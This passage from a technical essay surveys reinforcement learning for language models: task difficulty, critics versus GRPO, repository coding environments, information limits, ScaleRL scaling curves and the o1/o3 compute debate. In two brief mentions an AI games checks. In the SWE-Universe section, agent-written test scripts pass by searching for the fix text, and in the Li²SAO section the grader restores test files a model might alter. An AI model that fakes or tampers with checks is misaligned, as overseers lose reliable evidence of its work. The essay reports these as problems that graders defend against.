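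To test the effect of difficulty directly, they trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 problems of a single level. They called a problem easy if the student passed 81% to 91% of the time, medium at 41% to 59% and hard at 5% to 16%. Easy problems gave the quickest early gains. Medium problems took slightly longer but produced equal or better results overall, and clearly better ones on the medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench. The model learned slowly from hard problems because it rarely earned a reward.

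The order of the problems, or curriculum, made less difference. The researchers compared these schedules, each over 40,000 steps:

- **Easy to hard.** The model learned quickly and did well on easy questions, but lagged on harder ones.
- **Medium to easy.** Results were more balanced and scores on medium questions were higher, though hard questions gained little. After the switch to easier problems, at about 20,000 steps, scores on medium and hard questions stopped rising and sometimes slipped.
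- **Hard to easy.** The model learned slightly more slowly than when it began with medium problems, and repeated runs varied much more, because early progress depended on a few lucky successes.
- **All levels mixed throughout.** The easy problems dominated.

The researchers built 1,012 chains of related problems to test whether a model learns a hard problem more readily after practising simpler versions of it. One chain starts with the problem of the two compass bearings, moves on to finding the smallest sector that contains a whole list of bearings, and ends with doing this for every point in a network. A model trained on such chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems than one trained on unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The differences on outside benchmarks were marginal.

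Using more varied problems helped more clearly. One run trained the model on 20,000 problems of a single kind, in which it had to write a function that reproduces given outputs. Another run used 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, working back from an output to an input, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The varied set gave better mathematics scores. On LiveCodeBench, it gave a slightly lower pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, but a higher pass@10, the share solved at least once in ten attempts.

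These models are small and answered without writing out their reasoning, and the researchers repeated each run only two or three times. The difficulty labels are also approximate. GPT-OSS itself, on a low reasoning setting, was the student that set them, so most problems were probably harder for an 8-billion-parameter model than their labels suggest.

It is uncertain whether the method would work for the best models, which have no stronger teacher. It might, because writing a function and running it is easier than inferring the function from examples. GPT-OSS could already write problems that it often failed to solve when it reasoned less. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes another approach, in which strong models break a hard problem into a tree of easier ones, but this also relies on teachers that can solve the original problem.

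### Whether a critic helps

GRPO is a simplified version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from OpenAI. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward an unfinished attempt will earn. Suppose the critic estimates a 30% chance of success before the model writes a certain line and a 60% chance afterwards. If PPO relies fully on the critic, that line gets an advantage of +0.3. PPO can therefore credit individual steps, which GRPO cannot. However, training the critic takes extra computation, and its predictions may be wrong. Developers can make PPO rely less on these predictions and more on the final result.

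After R1, most open-source developers stopped using a critic. Patel and AJ expected the large laboratories to keep using their own versions of PPO, which differ from the public version.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data. Only 96 of the runs involved language models. The rest used two simple control tasks, a pendulum and a simulated running cheetah, where researchers can estimate the ideal direction of an update very precisely. The language models were a 3-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter agent that typed commands into a terminal.

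PPO usually did better with few attempts per update. On the terminal tasks, it led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but the two methods finished within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the estimated computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting, but the mathematics runs, which the researchers repeated three times, followed the same pattern.

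A larger batch averages out noise but does not correct a critic's systematic errors. Wei and colleagues describe the quality of an update by its cosine similarity to the ideal one, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. On average this is about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of attempts per update, ν measures the noise, and c is the similarity that the method would reach with unlimited attempts. A critic tends to lower ν, but relying on it heavily also lowers c.

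The noise grows as attempts get longer. For GRPO in the cheetah task, ν rose from 144 when an attempt lasted five actions to 4,032 when it lasted 200. With 1,024 attempts per update, that increase would reduce the similarity from 94% of its maximum to 45%. When attempts in the pendulum task lasted five actions, GRPO needed four attempts per update to overtake a PPO that relied heavily on its critic. When they lasted 200 actions, it needed 65,536. Language models differ too much from these tasks for the numbers to carry over, but spreading a single reward over more steps is a problem for both.

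### From single functions to whole repositories

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing software, which can contain thousands of files. To train a model on such work, a developer needs environments. Each environment includes a task, the software the model works in, and a check that scores the result. Most come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When someone reports a bug there, another programmer may submit a fix as a pull request, often with new tests. The bug report can serve as the task and the tests as the check, and the fix shows that the task is possible.

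In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this process at Alibaba. They collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and removed those that were too large or had no recognisable tests. They gave priority to requests linked to a reported issue, which left about one million candidates. An AI agent then tried to install each project with everything it depends on and wrote a script to check the fix. The script had to fail on the faulty code and succeed on the repaired code. Some scripts met this condition by searching the files for the text of the fix without running the program, so the researchers used a language model to detect and reject them.

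The agent succeeded with 75.9% of the candidates. Adding some pull requests that had no linked issue brought the total to 807,693 environments from over 52,000 projects, or about 2.4% of the initial pull requests. In a separate test of 320 pull requests, the agent built working environments for 85% of those in Python but only 57.5% of those in C and C++.

Making good environments is harder than making many of them. Chen and colleagues found vague task descriptions and tests that did not match them, and the AI judge they built to find such faults was right only 79% of the time. A faulty test can reward wrong code or penalize correct code. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which Alibaba trained partly on these environments, scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. That score reflects all of the model's training, so it is weak evidence of how much the environments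 contributed.

Developers can also create tasks by inserting bugs into working software. *SWE-MILE* (2026) mentions SWE-smith, a collection of tens of thousands of tasks made this way from real projects. According to *SERA* (2026), creating one such task and having Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempt it costs about $0.52. At that rate, a million tasks would cost roughly half a million dollars. A smaller model can learn by imitating a stronger model's solutions, but this mostly limits it to what the stronger model can do. The strongest models have no stronger model to imitate, which is one reason their developers may need RL.

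*Li²SAO* (2026) describes how software scores a model's attempt at a repository task. The software starts a fresh copy of the project, applies the model's changes and restores the protected test files in case the model altered them. It then runs the tests. The reward is 1 only if the tests for the bug now pass and all the tests that passed before still do, and 0 otherwise. A model that fixes the bug but breaks an unrelated feature therefore gets 0.

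*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports results for a coding agent before and after this kind of training. The agent was first fine-tuned on examples, then trained with RL.

| Test tasks | Base model | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 270 held-out tasks, pass@1 | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| The same tasks, pass@8 | 46.7% | 51.1% | 60.7% |
| The 180 from projects used in training, pass@1 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 44.4% |
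| The 90 from other projects, pass@1 | 28.9% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 tasks, pass@1 | 2.3% | 15.7% | 20.2% |

RL improved the model almost exactly as much on unfamiliar projects as on familiar ones, so the model did not merely learn particular codebases. On SWE-bench Pro, fine-tuning added 13.4 points and RL only 4.5. The base model solved only 7.4% of those tasks at least once in eight attempts. If a developer had started RL directly on tasks this hard, every attempt would have failed in more than nine groups out of ten, and those groups would have given the model nothing to learn from. Fine-tuning on examples first can help a model succeed often enough to learn from RL.

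### What long attempts cost

The agents that Wei and colleagues trained averaged 26 to 30 turns per attempt, where a turn might be running a command and reading its output. Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. The run that used 342 GPU-hours made 200 updates with 512 attempts each, or 102,400 attempts in total, so it averaged about 12 seconds of GPU time per attempt. The model was small, and this figure excludes the time used by the CPUs that ran the sandboxes.

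Longer tasks also slow training. Patel and AJ point out that tasks where a model operates a computer can last several hours, and the environment must keep running throughout. If every update had to wait for the slowest attempt, expensive chips would sit idle. Wei and colleagues therefore let training continue while attempts were still running. They used attempts from versions of the model up to four updates old, although older attempts reflect less accurately what the current model would do.

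If attempts take a lot of compute, it makes sense to learn more from each one. A critic is one way to do this. Another is to copy the environment partway through an attempt and have the model continue differently from there, which shows whether a particular step helped. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports that the second method beat ordinary GRPO by 3 to 6.5 points on each of the ten largest projects in SWE-bench Verified. On Django, a widely used web framework, pass@1 rose from 31.8% to 38.2%.

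The agent in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* also learned from more than whether it passed or failed. Ordinary GRPO raised its score from 35.2% to 39.6%. The score rose another 3.4 points with an extra reward for checking its own work and credit for particular tokens. When the researchers shuffled this credit onto the wrong tokens, the score was only 40.0%, which suggests that it matters which tokens get the credit. The differences are small, though, since 3.4 points on 270 tasks is about nine tasks.

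### How much one pass or fail can teach

Toby Ord used information theory to argue that the problem goes deeper. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a model passes with probability p, learning whether it passed provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.81 bits when p is 0.25 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, because a failure that everyone expected is hardly news.

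Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares RL with pretraining, where the model learns from every token and gets about 3 bits of information per token for most of the training. Reasoning models at the time generated roughly 10,000 tokens or more per attempt, so RL gave them less than 0.0001 bits per token, some 30,000 times less than pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, RL gives about three million times less.

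The figure for pretraining is open to question. OpenAI's loss of 0.76 on its own code corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token, part of which is randomness that no model can learn to predict. Even so, the gap at 10,000 tokens would be about ten-thousandfold.

Ord noted that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a developer could raise the limit for RL by rewarding partial success. He also conceded that some information is worth more than other information. For example, whether a program works matters more to a programmer than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

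This last point is the basis of the reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author had at first agreed with Ord. RL often brings large gains within a few hundred or thousand steps, and sometimes noticeable ones within ten, which would be impossible if only the amount of information mattered. The post's explanation is that most of the information in pretraining helps predict details irrelevant to the task, while all the information from RL concerns success. As evidence, it cites that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts usually works less well than RL, although such fine-tuning provides a signal for every token and should work much better if quantity were decisive. The post presents this theory as speculative, and RL may also do better in this comparison because it learns from failed attempts too.

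Part of Ord's argument still holds despite this reply. A few bits of relevant information can redirect a model that already has most of the skills a task requires, but they could never teach it a language from scratch. According to the post, this is why RL needs a strong base model, and why developers increasingly add a stage called mid-training. In this stage, they continue pretraining on material that resembles the tasks to come, such as records of agents using tools, until the model succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

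Ord guessed that RL makes models very good at the tasks they practise but improves them less at everything else. He also expected the shortage of information to get worse as tasks grow longer, and quoted the programmer Steve Newman on month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..." A developer could avoid that by scoring parts of the project along the way, but someone would then have to decide which parts count as progress and write reliable checks for them.

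## ScaleRL: whether gains from RL can be predicted

The argument from code assumes that models keep improving as developers use more computation for RL. In pretraining, developers can check this with relatively little computation by fitting a scaling law to small runs and using it to predict the performance of a large one. RL had no accepted equivalent when Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They worked mainly at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They named their best-performing training recipe ScaleRL.

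Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, the model was trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems with a method close to GRPO. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, 16 times each, and recorded the average pass rate. They repeated part of the work on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

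### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the score after C GPU-hours of RL, and R0 is the score before RL begins. A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited computation (unrelated to the advantage, which GRPO's formula also calls A). C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, A − R0. B sets the curve's steepness. Reaching 90% of the possible gain takes 9^(1/B) times as much computation as reaching half of it, which is nine times as much if B is 1 and three times as much if B is 2.

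Here is an invented example, with R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours of RL | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.236 | – |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.164 |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.164 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.032 |

The model's score levels off just under 0.60, however long training continues. Someone who stopped at 100,000 GPU-hours would have seen two equal gains and might expect a third, to about 0.73.

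Far beyond C_mid, the sigmoid behaves much like the scaling law for pretraining, because the distance left to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B). But the exponents are very different: in the pretraining example, the exponent was 0.05, and ten times the computation removed 11% of the reducible loss. Khatri and colleagues measured a B of 1.70 in their longest run, so ten times the computation would remove about 98% of the remaining distance. An RL run can therefore achieve nearly all of its possible gain with a practical amount of computation, which no pretraining run comes close to doing.

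### How well the forecasts held

The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a run, predicted the rest, and then kept training to check the prediction. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems, because the score rises very fast then and does not yet follow the curve. In the longest run, they fitted the 8-billion-parameter model's scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and trained it to 100,000. For Scout, they fitted scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours and trained to 45,000. In both cases the later scores lay close to the predicted curve.

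The predicted ceiling depended on the choice of curve. An ordinary power law fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 with or without those hours, and the model did level off near 0.65.

These tests were easier than the lengths of the runs suggest, because most of the improvement came early. With the fitted values for the longest run (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run could have added at most about 0.03 to the score. Scout likewise went from 90% to 98%. The experiments show that a developer can predict where a run will level off once it has begun to do so, but they are much weaker evidence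 that anyone could predict the whole curve from its early part.

The forecasts also require a stable run. The researchers' first baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its attempts grew so long that the software had to cut them off. Their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted before such a breakdown cannot be used to predict it, so ScaleRL is predictable partly because Khatri and colleagues had already removed the choices that made training fail.

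### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Three repetitions of the same ScaleRL run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Some changes had clearly larger effects:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8-billion-parameter model, 768 attempts per update, about 14,000 tokens per attempt | 0.610 | 2,542 |
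| Larger batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

A larger batch and longer attempts both raised the ceiling, but the model took over four times as long to make half of its gain, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong settings. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 79% of its possible gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer attempts had made only 18%. Fitting a curve is useful in practice because it lets a developer compare the predicted final performance of two methods as well as their current performance.

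Numerical precision had one of the largest effects among the changes to the algorithm. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Even small mismatches distort the probability ratio that GRPO and similar algorithms rely on. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

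Another large gain came from changing how an update treats tokens whose probability has already moved a lot. GRPO's clipping drops these tokens from the update, while a newer method, CISPO, caps their weight but keeps them in the update. In the first comparisons, CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the exact clipping limit the researchers chose.

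Other choices mostly changed the speed. One was to send each new version of the model to the generating chips immediately, even mid-attempt, so that fewer chips sat idle. Neither the way the software scaled the advantages nor the number of attempts per problem, for a fixed total batch size, made much difference to speed or ceiling.

The distinction between changes that raise the ceiling and changes that affect speed is not firm. When Khatri and colleagues took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, all the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other. Going back to DAPO now mainly slowed training, and going back to lower precision hardly hurt the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did hurt Scout. The paper's abstract lists the order and selection of problems among the things that mainly affect speed. Yet in the first comparisons, dropping problems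 that the model already solved at least 90% of the time had raised the ceiling. Several of these choices probably repair overlapping faults, so removing any one does little damage while the others remain, and its effect on the ceiling can't be assumed to be fixed.

### Whether a ceiling is a wall

The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model trained on one set of problems, with one recipe and a fixed limit on reasoning length. The formula assumes that the model and training data stay fixed. In a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, the model went through the same problems about ten times, and ScaleRL dropped those the model had mastered, so it is not surprising that the gains dwindled.

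On the fitted curve, doubling the longest run again, to 200,000 GPU-hours, would add less than 0.01 to the score. A developer who reaches such a ceiling can change the model instead of training for longer. Scout, a larger model, passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL computation the smaller model used. That comparison leaves out pretraining, which takes more computation for a larger model, so it does not show that Scout used less computation overall.

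Better pretraining may also raise the ceiling for a model of the same size. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where small models can learn something useful and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning in chess moves. They then applied GRPO, rewarding the models only for solving a whole puzzle. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the smallest amount of RL they considered and −0.99 at the largest.

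Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. The researchers found the same two patterns when they applied RL to versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. These models are tiny by industry standards, but the results support Brockman's claim that a better pretrained model learns faster in RL. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of computation to use for RL grew with total computation, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Starting RL early, from a weakly pretrained model, gave poor results.

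The evidence on new tasks is mixed. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together, the ceiling for mathematics was 0.595, compared with 0.610 for mathematics alone, a difference within their margin of error. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by contrast, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that adding code improved mathematics scores. After 200 steps of RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 33.1% on the 2024 AIME competition. With 5,000 coding problems added, it scored 46.2%. AIME has only 30 problems and each setup was run once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Sancaktar and colleagues gained more from well-chosen problems than from a larger number of them. New tasks seem to raise the ceiling when they teach the model something the old ones did not, and counting environments does not measure this.

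A scaling wall for the whole field would mean that performance ceilings stopped rising even as developers used better base models, harder tasks and improved algorithms. Khatri and colleagues compared only two models, mostly on one collection of problems, so their work cannot rule out such a wall. It does show that a flat curve in one RL run is poor evidence for one.

### The straight line in newer work

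Much of the work published in 2026 replaces the sigmoid with a log-linear law, which has no ceiling:

R(C) = R_ref + b log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at some reference amount of computation, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. Microsoft's researchers sought gains of this kind for MAI-Thinking-1. Shen and colleagues derive the law from the sigmoid, whose middle is almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of computation. The slope at the midpoint is 0.58 × B × (A − R0) per tenfold increase. They chose the straight line because most of their runs ended before the curve began to flatten, and such data cannot determine a ceiling.

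Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that during RL training of the company's model, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts both grew log-linearly. Meta also shows accuracy rising smoothly on tasks the model had not seen, which is better evidence that it was learning something general. But one would expect a straight line over the range Meta plotted whether the ceiling is close or very far away. The line also cannot continue indefinitely, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.

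Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on their two Qwen runs. They fitted each law to the scores up to step 200, continued training to step 350, and compared the predictions with the results. By step 350, the runs had used nearly twice as many GPU-hours as at step 200. The two laws had fitted the scores up to step 200 about equally well, and the researchers proved that both are good approximations over a short enough range in a simplified model of RL. A good fit therefore gives little reason to prefer one law over the other.

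During the extra training, scores from the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. Scores from the run that included code began to level off, and the line increasingly overestimated them, even on mathematics tests. Forecasts at twice the computation used for fitting were fairly reliable for mathematics tests but much less reliable for coding and planning tests. Khatri and colleagues had forecast performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also forecast performance on tests from other fields, which is harder and closer to what a developer wants to know.

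Their ceilings for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench show that a fitted ceiling can mean very little. The run that included code scored 36.7% at step 200. Fitting its scores against GPU-hours gives a ceiling of 48.5%, which leaves the model nearly 12 points to gain, but fitting the same scores against training steps gives 38.0%, which means it has almost finished improving. For the run on mathematics alone, the fit gave a ceiling of 100%, with half of the gain still to come after a million GPU-hours, because the data contained no sign of a ceiling.

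There is less evidence for the argument's second premise for code than for mathematics. The main evidence is ScaleRL's joint run, in which scores on new coding problems also followed the predicted curve. Scores rose more gradually for code than for mathematics (B was 1.09 for code and 2.05 for mathematics), so a larger share of the gain came late.

### How much RL the leading companies do

To place a leading model on one of these curves, an outsider would need its scores on a fixed set of tasks at several known amounts of RL computation. Companies tend to publish only part of this. DeepSeek is unusually open. Khatri and colleagues cite its figure of 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL training, equal to 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues' own longest run took the same number of GPU-hours, on newer chips. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL computation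 from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, but the starting amounts are not stated.

Meta's charts for Muse Spark measure RL in steps, but the compute per step varies with how many attempts it includes and how long they run. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, an update aimed at programming. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and made the training environments more varied. Meta evidently still expected more RL on code to improve the model, but the statement doesn't include how much compute the improvement took.

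The computation needed to scale RL depends heavily on its starting share. If a developer begins at DeepSeek's 3.75% and keeps pretraining the same size, the first tenfold increase in RL raises the total computation for training by about a third. The second multiplies the total by about three and a half, because RL now takes nearly four times as much computation as pretraining. Under the log-linear law, both increases bring the same gain in score. RL could therefore seem to offer a way around a scaling wall with little extra computation while it was a small part of the total, but soon afterwards take as much computation to scale as pretraining.

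## The o1 and o3 charts: more training or more thinking

A developer who finds further RL too expensive can let the model think for longer instead. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. In the left-hand chart, accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computation for RL. In the right-hand chart, it rose as the finished model used more computation on each question. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and the points in both charts lay close to a straight line. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so readers could not tell how much computation either chart covered.

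When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed one more training curve, which plotted accuracy on another version of AIME against the computation used for RL. The curve covered three tenfold increases in computation for o1 and a fourth for o3. Both models are long out of date, but leading companies rarely publish such curves, and much of the debate about how much computation RL requires still relies on these.

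### Ord's reading of the slopes

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord used the difference in slope between the lines in the two o1 charts to work out how much RL it takes to match a given amount of extra thinking. He read both horizontal axes as covering a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 16.5 percentage points when used for RL and 30 when used for inference.

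To compare them, Ord asked how much RL it would take to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in computation, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times the computation. The slope is similar on the o3 chart, where 10,000 times the computation raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so 60 points would take about 7,400 times as much. Ord rounds the RL figure to 10,000, compared with 100 for inference compute.

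Ord's rounding slightly favors his argument. The straight line is also an approximation, since he presumes that the points lie in the middle of an S-curve. Fitting a logistic curve from 0% to 100% through the same endpoints gives about 11,000 for the o1 chart and about 4,500 for the o3 chart. The data support a range of several thousand to ten thousand better than any single figure.

By Ord's rule of thumb, it takes two tenfold increases in RL compute to match the gain from one tenfold increase in inference compute. Ten times as much RL is therefore worth about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. The unrounded slopes give a similar factor, between 3.3 and 3.5.

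Ord also found about the same slope for inference with Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on a version of AIME, and with several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. He acknowledges that for other combinations of model and benchmark, scores level off before 80% or rise more slowly. His figure for inference therefore describes a common but favorable case, and RL compares better with inference where thinking longer helps less.

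OpenAI's charts show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL. The pretraining losses OpenAI later published are almost the same for the base models of o1 and o3, so better pretraining is unlikely to explain the gain. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens for the same scores on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This adds little independent support, because it fits the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, and Ord inferred that increase from the pattern itself.

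Ord thought the poor slope fit his argument that each RL attempt carries very little information. A constant shortage of information would move the curve to the right without flattening it, because ten times the computation would still bring ten times the information. The curve flattens only if the shortage gets worse during training, which could happen if attempts get longer. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computation grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in computation then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. DeepSeek saw R1-Zero's answers grow steadily longer during RL. If the same thing happened to o1, part of the poor slope came from how OpenAI ran the training, and a developer could improve it by keeping attempts short where the task allows.

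### How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

The two kinds of scaling are hard to separate, because RL also teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. In posts earlier that October, Ord (2025) tried to measure how much each contributed. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, which lacked this reasoning training and was probably the model Anthropic developed 3.7 from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a trend line through them. He counted the vertical distance from Sonnet 3.6 up to the line as the gain from RL at a fixed answer length, and the rise along the line, to answers about 30 times as long in one example, as the gain from inference. On the three benchmarks he examined, inference accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the total improvement.

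By this division, most of the improvement came with a higher cost per question, which does not fall as the number of customers grows. Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them, so using 30 times the tokens per answer is expensive. The percentages do not mean that Sonnet 3.6 could have made most of the same gain just by writing 30 times as much, because without the training, a model tends to lose its way or stop early, and the extra tokens bring little.

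### Why the first increases were nearly free

Ord's explanation for why such inefficient RL still paid off is its low starting share, as in the calculation from DeepSeek's 3.75%. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining and the pretraining run stays the same size, the costs are:

| RL computation (pretraining = 1) | Total training computation | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.1 times |
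| 1 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

Under Ord's rule, each of these steps brings the same benefit as using about three times as many tokens per answer. The first step requires 9% more training computation, and the third requires 450% more.

Ord suggested that the move from o1 to o3 resembled the first step. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied that the company had already finished the second, using about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In the October essay, he expected that a further tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. The paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, followed in November and allowed for "another jump or two"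 from 10 or 100 times as much RL.

RL can still be worthwhile when it is no longer cheap, because generating longer answers also costs money. The third step in the table adds computation equal to nine pretraining runs. Getting the same improvement by tripling the tokens in every answer would add twice what the company already spends on running the model. The two options cost the same if the company spends 4.5 times the cost of pretraining on running the model, and RL is cheaper if it spends more. For the fourth step, the threshold is 45 times. The third step could therefore make sense for a company with a very popular model, but not for one with few customers. This calculation leaves out the cost of new environments, which a developer needs because gains on a fixed set of problems level off, as they did in the ScaleRL runs.

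### A million times the computation

Ord's most pessimistic figure comes from a comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord cites two studies, Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI. Both estimate that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the same improvement would take a million times as much RL compute.

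Ord estimated that the industry had already increased the computation used for RL about a millionfold by late 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. The next millionfold increase would multiply that total by about a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Ord calculated that to use a million times the computation, xAI would have to replace each chip with five data centres the size of the original and use as much electricity as the world does in five years.

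This figure is much shakier than the comparison between RL and inference because it chains two uncertain exchange rates, and small errors in a slope grow over such a distance. The unrounded slope from the o1 chart gives an increase of about 290,000 times, and the o3 slope gives about 640,000, both just as impossible in practice. But if a better method made the RL line as steep as the inference line, the requirement would fall to 1,000 times, which is very expensive but no longer absurd. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the slope staying where it was in 2024 and early 2025.

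### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) disputes two things, one of which is the slope. It agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that more thinking is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes, the charts have few data points, and scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders cannot see.

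Ord's November paper had already answered part of this by reproducing a later version of the o1 charts, in which OpenAI labelled the relative amounts of computation. The labels confirm that both axes cover a hundredfold range. The absolute amounts remain secret, and the charts still have few points. All the training curves come from one company and one mathematics competition, so they are weak evidence about RL on code.

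Epoch AI's stronger objection is that RL methods have improved. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of total costs, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks. To show how much the method can matter, Epoch AI cites a study in which a recipe labelled Scaled RL, apparently the ScaleRL of Khatri and colleagues, had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold, the same as for inference.

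As Epoch AI points out, those experiments used far less computation than o1 or o3. A steep curve can also reach its ceiling sooner. The o3 chart already includes any improvement OpenAI made to its method between o1 and o3, and even so, the overall slope was only about half the slope for inference. Whether later methods did better is unknown, because no leading company has published a comparable curve for a newer model.

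Any exchange rate between training and thinking is also of limited use to a developer, because more thinking helps only until the model's scores level off. RL has let models complete tasks that earlier ones could not do with any amount of inference compute, and Epoch AI gives many of METR's software tasks as examples.

### The falling price of the same result

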